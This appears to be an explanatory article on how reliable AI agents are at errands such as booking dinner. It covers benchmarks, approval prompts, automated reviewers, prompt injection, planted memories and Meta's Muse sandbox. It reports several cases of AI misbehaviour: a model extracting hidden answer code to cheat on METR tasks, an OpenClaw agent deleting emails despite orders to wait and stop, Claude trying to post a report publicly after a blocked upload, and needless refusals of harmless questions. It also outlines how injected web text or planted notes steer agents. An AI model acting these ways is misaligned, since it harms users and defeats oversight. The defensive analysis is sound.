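For any average success rate p̄, pass^k lies between p̄ᵏ, when every task is equally likely to succeed, and p̄, when each task either always or never succeeds. At the same average success rate, most users would be better off with an assistant that always fails at the same tasks than with one that could fail at any task on any attempt. They would soon learn that the consistent assistant can't handle a certain restaurant's website, for example, and an engineer could reproduce the fault at the first attempt.

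### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's difficulty, because booking a table through a website takes many more steps than booking the same table through a structured interface. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given probability. It isn't how long the model can run by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

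METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

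A model's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. According to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%. Extending a curve through those two points to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. This is only a rough guide to how short tasks must be for near-certain success. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

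A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have since grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's best-known figures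 use the 50% threshold, so they don't show that these models can be trusted with any given week-long job.

The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in a March note on its modelling, none longer than 30 hours, and later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

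Cheating can also distort the measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

A person can book dinner in perhaps 15 minutes, far less than a work week, but the booking depends on a remark about peanuts from months earlier. METR's tasks, by contrast, are self-contained, with success criteria that software can check, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

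The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What current tests show

Tests of everyday assistants differ in how much the model has to do. Answering a question correctly doesn't show that a model can change a booking without damaging anything else.

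| Test | What the model does | Acting or answering |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Serves a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database | Acting |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a computer through its screen | Acting |
| APEX-Agents | Does office work across several programs | Acting |
| Epoch's work tasks | Gathers context, uses tools and produces finished work | Acting |
| GAIA | Browses the web and handles files to find an answer | Acting, mostly in order to answer |
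| Humanity's First Exam | Answers short questions about text and images | Answering only |

The most detailed study of repeated attempts is Princeton's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as changing a flight or obtaining a refund. It excluded the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

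Each agent attempted every task five times with the same wording, and the researchers also tested five rewordings of each request. In separate runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. They measured the consistency of outcomes on a task as

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four times 0.36 and three times 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is about predictability and leaves ability to the accuracy score.

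Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low in every model. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

The weighting of the overall reliability score behind this trend is debatable. Consistent outcomes account for only a ninth of the score, the same share as taking similar steps in a similar order, which matters little to someone who just wants a table booked. But consistency of outcomes was also poor when measured separately, so the problem isn't just a result of the weighting. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced, and later models may be more reliable.

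In the other tests, most agents coped well with failing tools and altered formats, but several did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. For example, a booking assistant might handle "get us a table on Friday" but fail on "we need somewhere to eat Friday, six of us". Newer models broke fewer of τ-bench's rules. The most common violations across all models were wrong charges and refunds, which would be a problem for an assistant that pays deposits.

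Rabanser and colleagues set the randomness of the models' word choices to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and they warn that an assistant running with more randomness could be less consistent than their results suggest. Even at zero, small differences in how servers carry out calculations can change the output.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 72.6% is the average success rate on single attempts, pass^4, the rate of success on all four of four attempts, could be anywhere from 28% to 72.6%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. OpenAI ought to publish results from repeated attempts too, since it wants people to delegate tasks to its models.

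Top scores are similar on APEX-Agents, which gives models multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using Google's office programs. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5% (±4.7 points) and Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%. The difference is too small to show which model is better.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026) described 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

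A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stop after their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

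Epoch's result deserves weight because experienced people judged the work as they would judge a colleague's. But it covers only one employer and a few tasks, and booking dinner takes less originality than planning a research project. The performance gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores may be more useful to someone choosing an assistant, because it shows how poorly a general index can predict performance on a particular job.

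*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on easy questions instead of long tasks, without web search or other tools. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different details, such as counting the mugs without steam in different pictures. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, that is, gives 16 correct answers in a row.

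| Model | Single tries correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly but averaged 86% on the strict measure. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points on single tries and 29.4 points on the strict measure. Opus 5.5 refused some harmless questions on safety grounds, which accounts for 4.4 points of its shortfall.

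These results also show that a model's errors can be far from independent. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row about 70% of the time, well below the 92.4% it achieved. Its errors were mostly on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model never got right in six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

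Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had already answered incorrectly. The test is therefore useful for finding weak spots, but it is a poor estimate of how often an assistant will fail in ordinary use, where questions should cause fewer errors. People working without calculators or other aids solved 90.8% of the questions they were given from the final set.

Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, most often misjudged positions or directions, or miscounts. Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. These weaknesses are worrying in a model that has to find the right date in a picture of a calendar, though the test didn't involve clicking on calendars.

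### Testing one's own assistant

No public benchmark includes a particular user's notes, connectors or favourite restaurants, so anyone who plans to rely on an assistant should test it on their own kind of work. A developer can do this rigorously in a test environment with fake restaurants, a test payment card and spare email accounts. An ordinary user can try the assistant on a few low-stakes errands.

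The tasks should come from requests that people actually make, including vague ones. About 20 tasks is a manageable start. Some should depend on a stored note, as the dinner depends on the allergy, and some should contain an obstacle, such as a restaurant that fills up halfway through. At least one should be impossible, so that the correct result is to say that no suitable table exists. The tester should write down what counts as success before the first run, then have a person attempt the tasks to check that the instructions and expected results make sense. Nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had faults, which shows how easily a test can penalise a correct action.

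Each task then needs several runs from an identical starting point. Five runs with the original wording are enough to estimate pass^k for k up to 5. Five more runs, each with a different wording, test whether the assistant's success depends on how the task is phrased. With 20 tasks, this makes 200 runs. If the assistant succeeds in 90 of the 100 runs with the original wording and 81 of the 100 reworded ones, rewording has reduced its successes by a tenth. The tester can repeat some runs with a tool that times out or a website that has changed its layout.

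After each run, software should compare the whole environment with its state beforehand rather than rely on the assistant's final message, which may describe work it hasn't done. Any change beyond the expected booking and deposit, such as a second booking, an email to a guest or a deleted calendar entry, is a side effect and should make the run count as a failure, even if the table is correct. The answer key must be kept where the assistant can't reach it, given what GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's.

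Finally, the tester should give each kind of failure a cost. In this invented example, two assistants each attempt 100 bookings:

| Failure | Cost each | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up and tells the user | $5 | 10 | 2 |
| Books a second table and loses the deposit | $120 | 0 | 1 |
| Books a restaurant that can't serve a safe meal | $5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Successful runs | | 90 | 96 |
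| Total cost of failures | | $50 | $5,130 |

Assistant B succeeds more often but is far worse to rely on. The dollar figures are guesses, so the tester should check whether different figures change the ranking. Here, B would still be worse if the unsafe booking cost only $100. The scale that Rabanser and colleagues use weights violations too similarly for this purpose, since a severe one counts only four times as much as a minor one. They do keep safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster.

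Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If an assistant gets through n independent runs without a certain failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 3%, and the uncertainty is greater when the runs repeat the same 20 tasks. When a failure could put someone in hospital, it makes sense to build many more test cases around it, with allergies mentioned in passing, menus where peanut oil is easy to miss, and requests that name the satay house. After a single unsafe booking, the assistant should make no more bookings until someone has found the cause. The tester then adds the case to the test set and reruns the whole set after the repair and whenever the model or harness changes.

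## Deciding when the assistant must ask first

Testing and repair make an assistant's mistakes rarer, but some always remain. The user can catch a few of these if the assistant asks before it acts. But each question takes the user's time, and people who answer dozens of them tend to stop reading them. The assistant therefore needs a way to decide which actions to ask about.

### Sorting the actions

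The need for approval depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, what a mistake would cost, whether it affects other people, and how clearly the user asked for it. Four actions from the dinner compare as follows:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Other people affected | Did the user ask for it? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Friday's calendar | Nothing to undo | Almost none | None | By implication | Go ahead |
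| Hold a table without paying | Yes, by cancelling | A few minutes | The restaurant, slightly | Yes | Go ahead and tell the user |
| Pay the deposit | Only until Thursday | $120 | The restaurant | Yes, but without choosing the restaurant | Ask once, with the name and terms |
| Email the five guests | No | Confusion and embarrassment | Five people | No | Ask, showing the text and the recipients |

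The deposit is the hardest case to decide. The user told the assistant to pay $120 but hasn't seen who will receive it, and the allergy matters when choosing the restaurant. Sending the email is free, but it needs approval at least as much as the payment does, because nobody can unsend it and five people may rearrange their evening in response.

A more precise request can settle these matters in advance. A user who writes "book Osteria Blu for 7:30, pay the $120 deposit and send everyone the address" has already approved all three actions. Asking again would only be a nuisance, unless something has changed, such as the deposit rising to $180.

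### A rule for asking

Let e be the chance that an action is a mistake, q the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, L the loss if it goes through, and k the cost of the interruption. The assistant should ask when

e × q × L > k

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has picked the wrong restaurant, in which case the user would lose the whole $120. If asked, an attentive user notices 80% of such mistakes, but the interruption takes time and patience worth $1. Asking then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $120 = $4.80, so the assistant should ask. With a tired user who catches only 10% of mistakes, the benefit falls to $0.60, which is less than the $1 lost to the interruption.

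| | Attentive user | Tired user |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without asking | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Loss that asking prevents | $4.80 | $0.60 |
| Loss that remains after asking | $1.20 | $5.40 |

With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if the user catches more than one mistake in six. The payment is equally dangerous in both columns, so when the user is too tired for a question to be worthwhile, the assistant needs another safeguard, such as an automated check or a booking it can cancel for free.

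A large enough loss justifies asking even a tired user. If there is a 1% chance of an unsafe meal and the loss is $5,000, as in the scoring example for the two assistants, the expected loss is $50. Asking prevents an average of $5 of that. The question passes the test, but it is a poor safeguard on its own because $45 of the expected loss remains.

The user's chance of catching a mistake depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. "Allow payment of $120?" doesn't show that the money is going to the satay house, whereas "Pay $120 to the satay house? Your notes list a peanut allergy" is hard to misread. It also depends on what the user can know. A question about the date is nearly always useful, because users can say at once whether they meant this Friday or next. But they can't say whether Osteria Blu fries its food in peanut oil, so the assistant should ask the restaurant.

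The rule's weak point is estimating e. If the search through the user's notes missed the allergy, nothing in the model's context counts against the satay house, so its estimate of e will be low even though the mistake is serious. Developers can get better estimates for each type of action from test results. For a few types, such as payments and messages to other people, the harness should require approval however low the model's estimate of e is.

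### How products ask

In 2025, ChatGPT agent combined confirmations, supervision and refusals. According to the account of its training, OpenAI's tests found that the agent asked before only 91% of the actions that called for confirmation. It asked before every financial transaction and every change to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These figures don't show how often it asked needlessly or whether users read the questions.

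A supervised mode, Watch Mode, began when the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email or bank account. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This is safer than a single prompt because the user can see each step, but delegating the task then saves the user little time.

OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some tasks. In tests, it refused 97% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes ones, such as transfers between accounts. Two versions of its predecessor, Operator, had refused 92% and 98% of the high-stakes tasks. Refusal doesn't depend on the user paying attention, but it also blocks people who want to make a sensible transfer.

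The newer dots rely more on permission given in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users decide what a dot may do on its own and can set preferences through Custom Rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. A standing rule lets users think about permissions when they aren't in the middle of other work. But nobody can foresee every case, and a rule that allowed restaurant deposits of up to $150 would also allow one at the satay house.

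Organisations need to control agents that many people share. By default, OpenAI's workspace agents need human approval for any action that changes something in a connected app, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). An agent's builder can change this setting, so colleagues who use the agent may have weaker protection than the default. Administrators can switch off particular actions for everyone, and both administrators and builders can restrict the values an action accepts, for example by letting an agent send email only to company addresses.

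An assistant that makes payments, as Gemini can in its Tasks mode, also needs a spending cap. A cap limits L without requiring anyone's attention, but it has to cover the total as well as each payment, since ten deposits of $120 would pass a $150 per-payment limit and add up to $1,200. A cap on purchases is different from a cap on the cost of running the agent. The spending controls OpenAI described for workspace agents in April 2026 limit the credits the agents use, and at that time they did not include a separate budget for each agent.

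### How people supervise

All these designs assume that people pay some attention to what they approve. The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

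Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, according to the study's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Some of the increase may therefore come from people adjusting the settings. People who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

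Stepping in works well for programming, where a bad edit is usually easy to reverse, but less well for payments and emails, which take effect before anyone can react.

Users who receive prompts nearly always accept them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% from Anthropic's earlier research, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they are willing to say no. Plans may need correcting more often than commands, but they also give people something they can judge.

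By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Frequent prompts can evidently lead people to remove the protection completely, which is a strong argument for fewer prompts.

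Anthropic then tested directly whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

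If the user in the dinner example were no more alert than that, asking about the deposit would prevent an average loss of 82 cents, which isn't worth a $1 interruption. The testers probably had less reason to be careful than someone spending their own money, since nothing of theirs was at risk in the test environment. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Still, the early figure of 17% suggests that fewer prompts may not be enough to restore attention. Reminding users what is at stake may matter as much as the number of prompts.

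Psychologists noticed similar lapses long before AI agents. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within half an hour, and a 1999 flight simulation in which an automated aid sometimes failed to warn of a problem. People with the aid missed 41% of these problems, compared with 3% for people without it. A reliable assistant could have the same effect on a user who sees hundreds of correct bookings before the first wrong one.

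The same article cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 code reviews involving AI agents. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Reviewers may have become careless or learned that the code was usually good, and it is hard to tell which without planting mistakes, as Anthropic did.

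### Letting software review the actions

If people review routine actions poorly, software can do much of the reviewing. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and typed command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that some developers responded by skipping the checks. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, sends each tool call to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow it. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user.

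The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. For clearly dangerous commands like these, a tired human adds almost nothing to the automated check.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may work on different projects.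 Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work to find the classifier's weak spots. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files and projects it was protecting, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were harder than ordinary traffic, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use.

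A reviewer can also be too strict. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Needless blocks waste time and can push an agent towards a worse approach.

Agents sometimes try worse routes when something stops them. Inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the second attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex ends the run after repeated refusals, which OpenAI says is partly to make the reviewer harder for the agent to game.

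OpenAI evaluated that reviewer's convenience and safety separately. It measured convenience by checking the reviewer's decisions against requests that its own staff had approved in March 2026. Agreement with users is a poor measure of safety if users approve nearly everything, so OpenAI tested safety on constructed cases, including dangerous situations that rarely occur in its ordinary traffic.

A more basic limit applies to personal errands, where the risk can depend on facts about the user. Anyone who understands databases can see that a command to delete one is dangerous, but a payment to a satay house looks like any other restaurant deposit. A reviewer without the allergy note would approve it, and adding a second model without the note would help very little. The reviewer therefore needs access to the user's hard constraints, though even then it can't determine whether Friday's guests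 would prefer to sit outside.

This matters more now that automated review is spreading beyond programming. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published results cover only Claude Code, so they provide little evidence of how well the classifier judges purchases and invitations. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on.

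For the dinner, it seems best to let software review the routine steps and to ask the user once, when the restaurant and terms are known. The prompt could read "Osteria Blu, Friday 7:30, six people, kitchen told about your peanut allergy, $120 deposit refundable until Thursday. Book it?" This is more like a plan than a permission prompt, and the user can check every part of it from memory.

### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

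An assistant may also fail to ask at all. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, let an OpenClaw agent look through her main email account. The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

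Screenshots described by Krebs on Security (2026) show that Yue sent the assistant messages ordering it to stop, but they had no effect. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it, she said, "like I was defusing a bomb", and ended its processes by hand.

According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, Yue said her main inbox was so much larger than the test one that its contents triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost in the resulting summary. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, also names compaction as the cause. These reports make the explanation widely known, but they don't independently confirm it.

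The explanation is plausible. It accounts for the weeks of success on a small inbox, and it fits the finding that compaction drops instructions about what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of the task. Confirming it would require comparing the trajectory before and after the summary and checking that the instruction disappeared before the first deletion. The agent's later apology, in which it acknowledged breaking the rule, doesn't confirm the explanation, because a model can produce an apology from the user's complaint without any record of why the error happened.

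Compaction also doesn't fully explain why Yue's orders to stop failed, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held her messages until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. Compaction probably caused the deletions, though this isn't proven, and the orders to stop may have failed for a different reason.

### Rules in the context window and rules in the harness

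The remedy is the same whichever explanation is right. Yue's instruction was text in the context window, so it worked only while it stayed there and the model followed it. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, argues from Yue's case that developers should enforce such rules in the harness. Compaction can remove a prompt, or the model can give more weight to something else in the conversation, and in either case only the model itself is enforcing the rule it is supposed to obey.

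A harness can enforce approval by keeping a list of tools that need permission. When the model requests a deletion, the harness finds the tool on the list and holds the request. It shows the user the messages to be deleted, taken from the request itself and not from the model's description of it. If the user agrees, the harness records an approval for exactly those messages and runs the deletion once. If the model loses the instruction to ask first, it can still request the deletion, but the harness deletes nothing until the user agrees.

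The approval has to match the action closely. Permission to pay Osteria Blu $120 shouldn't cover a payment of $180 or a payment to another restaurant, and it should expire after use. Two hundred deletions should produce one prompt with a readable list, because two hundred separate prompts would encourage the reflexive clicking that Anthropic observed.

| Where the rule is | What it can cover | How it can fail |
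|---|---|---|
| In the model's context window | Anything the user can put into words | Compaction drops it, or the model doesn't follow it |
| In a separate reviewing model | Whether an action looks harmful or departs from the request | The reviewer misjudges the action or lacks a relevant fact |
| In the harness's ordinary code | Tools, amounts, recipients and recorded approvals | Nobody foresaw the case, or the agent has another route |

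Ordinary code is the most dependable of these methods but the least flexible. It can stop every email to anyone outside the user's contacts, but it can't enforce "don't write anything that would upset Sam". That instruction has to stay in the context window, perhaps with a second model to check the draft. To run OpenClaw-style persistent agents, OpenAI likewise combines several layers, including trusted control services, automated review and restrictions on what the agent's computer can reach.

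Rules in code can also have large gaps. Requiring approval for the "delete email" tool does nothing if the agent can delete the same messages by running a program in a terminal. Many Claude Code users had created such a gap by allowing every command that runs Python code, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores permissions that broad, because otherwise commands could bypass the classifier. Giving the agent a read-only email connection closes the gap more thoroughly, because the protection no longer depends on the agent following an instruction.

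The stop button belongs in the harness too. A message that says "stop" works only if the model acts on it, and the model may not read it until the current run is over. A button on the user's phone should make the harness refuse all further tool calls immediately, without waiting for the model.

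## Limiting the harm from errors and hostile content

A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and an agent working overnight can send an email or empty a folder before its user wakes up. Developers therefore also limit what the agent can do, which helps against accidents as well as attacks. In an account of how it contains its own agents, Anthropic points out that a password that never enters the agent's environment can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route.

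### How data turns into an instruction

At step 6 of the dinner task, the assistant reads on Osteria Blu's menu that the restaurant asks to be told about allergies, and it later puts the allergy on the booking form. That line is an instruction from someone other than the user, and the assistant is right to follow it because it helps do what the user asked.

Prompt injection exploits the same ability. It uses text in a web page, email or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Anyone who can add text to a page the assistant will read can try it, for example by leaving a restaurant review. According to OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent's risks, prompt injection can lead the agent to leak private data, do something the user didn't intend, or give a wrong answer.

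The weakness arises because the harness adds the restaurant's page to the same context window that holds the user's request. Database software can keep commands and data separate, so a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains, but a language model receives instructions and data together. The harness can mark where each passage came from, and developers train models to give a web page less authority than the user. But a model learns to follow those marks only through training, and it sometimes fails to do so. Developers also cannot train it to ignore every instruction on a web page, because it would then ignore the kitchen's request too.

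### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An injected instruction is most dangerous when the assistant has access to private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The dinner assistant meets all three conditions, since it has the user's notes and calendar, reads restaurants' websites and submits forms. An attacker could use a web page to instruct it to copy the notes into a form that the attacker receives.

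Taking away any one of the three prevents this theft, though each removal makes the assistant less useful.

| What the developer removes | Why the theft fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has nothing worth stealing | It doesn't know about the allergy |
| Untrusted content | No stranger can give it instructions | It can't read menus or reviews |
| The way out | The data stays where it is | The user has to submit the form |

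An agent that can't send anything can't leak a user's data, but it may still be able to damage that data, for example by deleting every appointment in a calendar.

A developer can also separate the three within one task. A subagent without access to the user's notes could read the menus and return only fixed fields, such as "peanut dishes: yes or no" and the size of the deposit. A hostile menu could still make it return a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction. The main agent would then choose a restaurant using these fields and the notes, without reading the menus.

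Another method is to track where information came from. Documentation from Microsoft describes software that labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or tied to the user's identity. If an untrusted email leads the model to request a tool that accepts only trusted input, the software blocks the request or, if the developer prefers, refers it to a person. But once a model has read an untrusted page, nobody can easily tell which of its later requests the page influenced. A cautious system has to treat them all as suspect, which means more questions for the user.

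Some tasks need all three ingredients at once. To book Osteria Blu, the assistant must send a fact about the user's health to a restaurant whose website it has just read. The prompt asking the user to approve the deposit can also cover this disclosure, as long as it shows what the booking form contains.

### Planted memories

Closing a conversation normally clears the context window, including any hostile instruction in it, but memory can carry the instruction into later sessions. If text on a page leads the assistant to save a false note, the harness may put that note into the context window weeks later, in a session that never opens the page, and the note will look like something the user said.

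Suppose an attacker gets the assistant to save a note that the user has outgrown a peanut allergy. Nothing unusual happens that day. When the assistant searches for a dinner restaurant the next month, a satay restaurant passes the allergy check. An engineer who reads only the trajectory from that search will see that the assistant followed its notes correctly.

A note about the user's health from a restaurant's website should never replace one from the user, and the harness can enforce this with ordinary code that checks the source field described earlier. The harness can also refuse to save anything from a session that has read untrusted content until the user has seen the proposed note, and keep old versions of the store so that someone can undo a bad change.

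The simplest protection is to switch memory off, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent prompt injections from stealing existing memories, but an agent that can't write to memory also can't save a note planted by an attacker. The company also limited what the agent's terminal could download to images and certain datasets, and said it might revisit both decisions. OpenAI's newer dots learn their users' preferences, so they need other protections against memory theft and planted notes.

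### How Meta contains Muse

Muse is a useful example to examine in detail because Meta has published much of its security design. According to Sheasha, the engineers assumed that attackers might target the agent through the data it reads, and designed the system to limit the damage.

Each user has a separate virtual machine. Inside it, the harness and the tools run in an isolated cell, which also holds the user's working files. The cell has its own file system and limited access to the core of the operating system. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta placed the security services outside the cell because the cell handles untrusted text.

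One of these services stores passwords and other credentials. According to Vellum, the agent uses placeholders, and the real credentials replace them only as a request leaves the machine. Vellum sells a competing assistant and is describing this one second-hand, but its account agrees with Meta's claim that the agent never receives real credentials. For purchases, Meta (2026) says that Muse can use Link, a Stripe payment service that generates a single-use card number.

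Separate models and classifiers check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for threats such as prompt injection. A program called Sentinel controls all contact with the outside world. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) adds that Sentinel first checks for an existing permission that covers the action and asks the user if it finds none.

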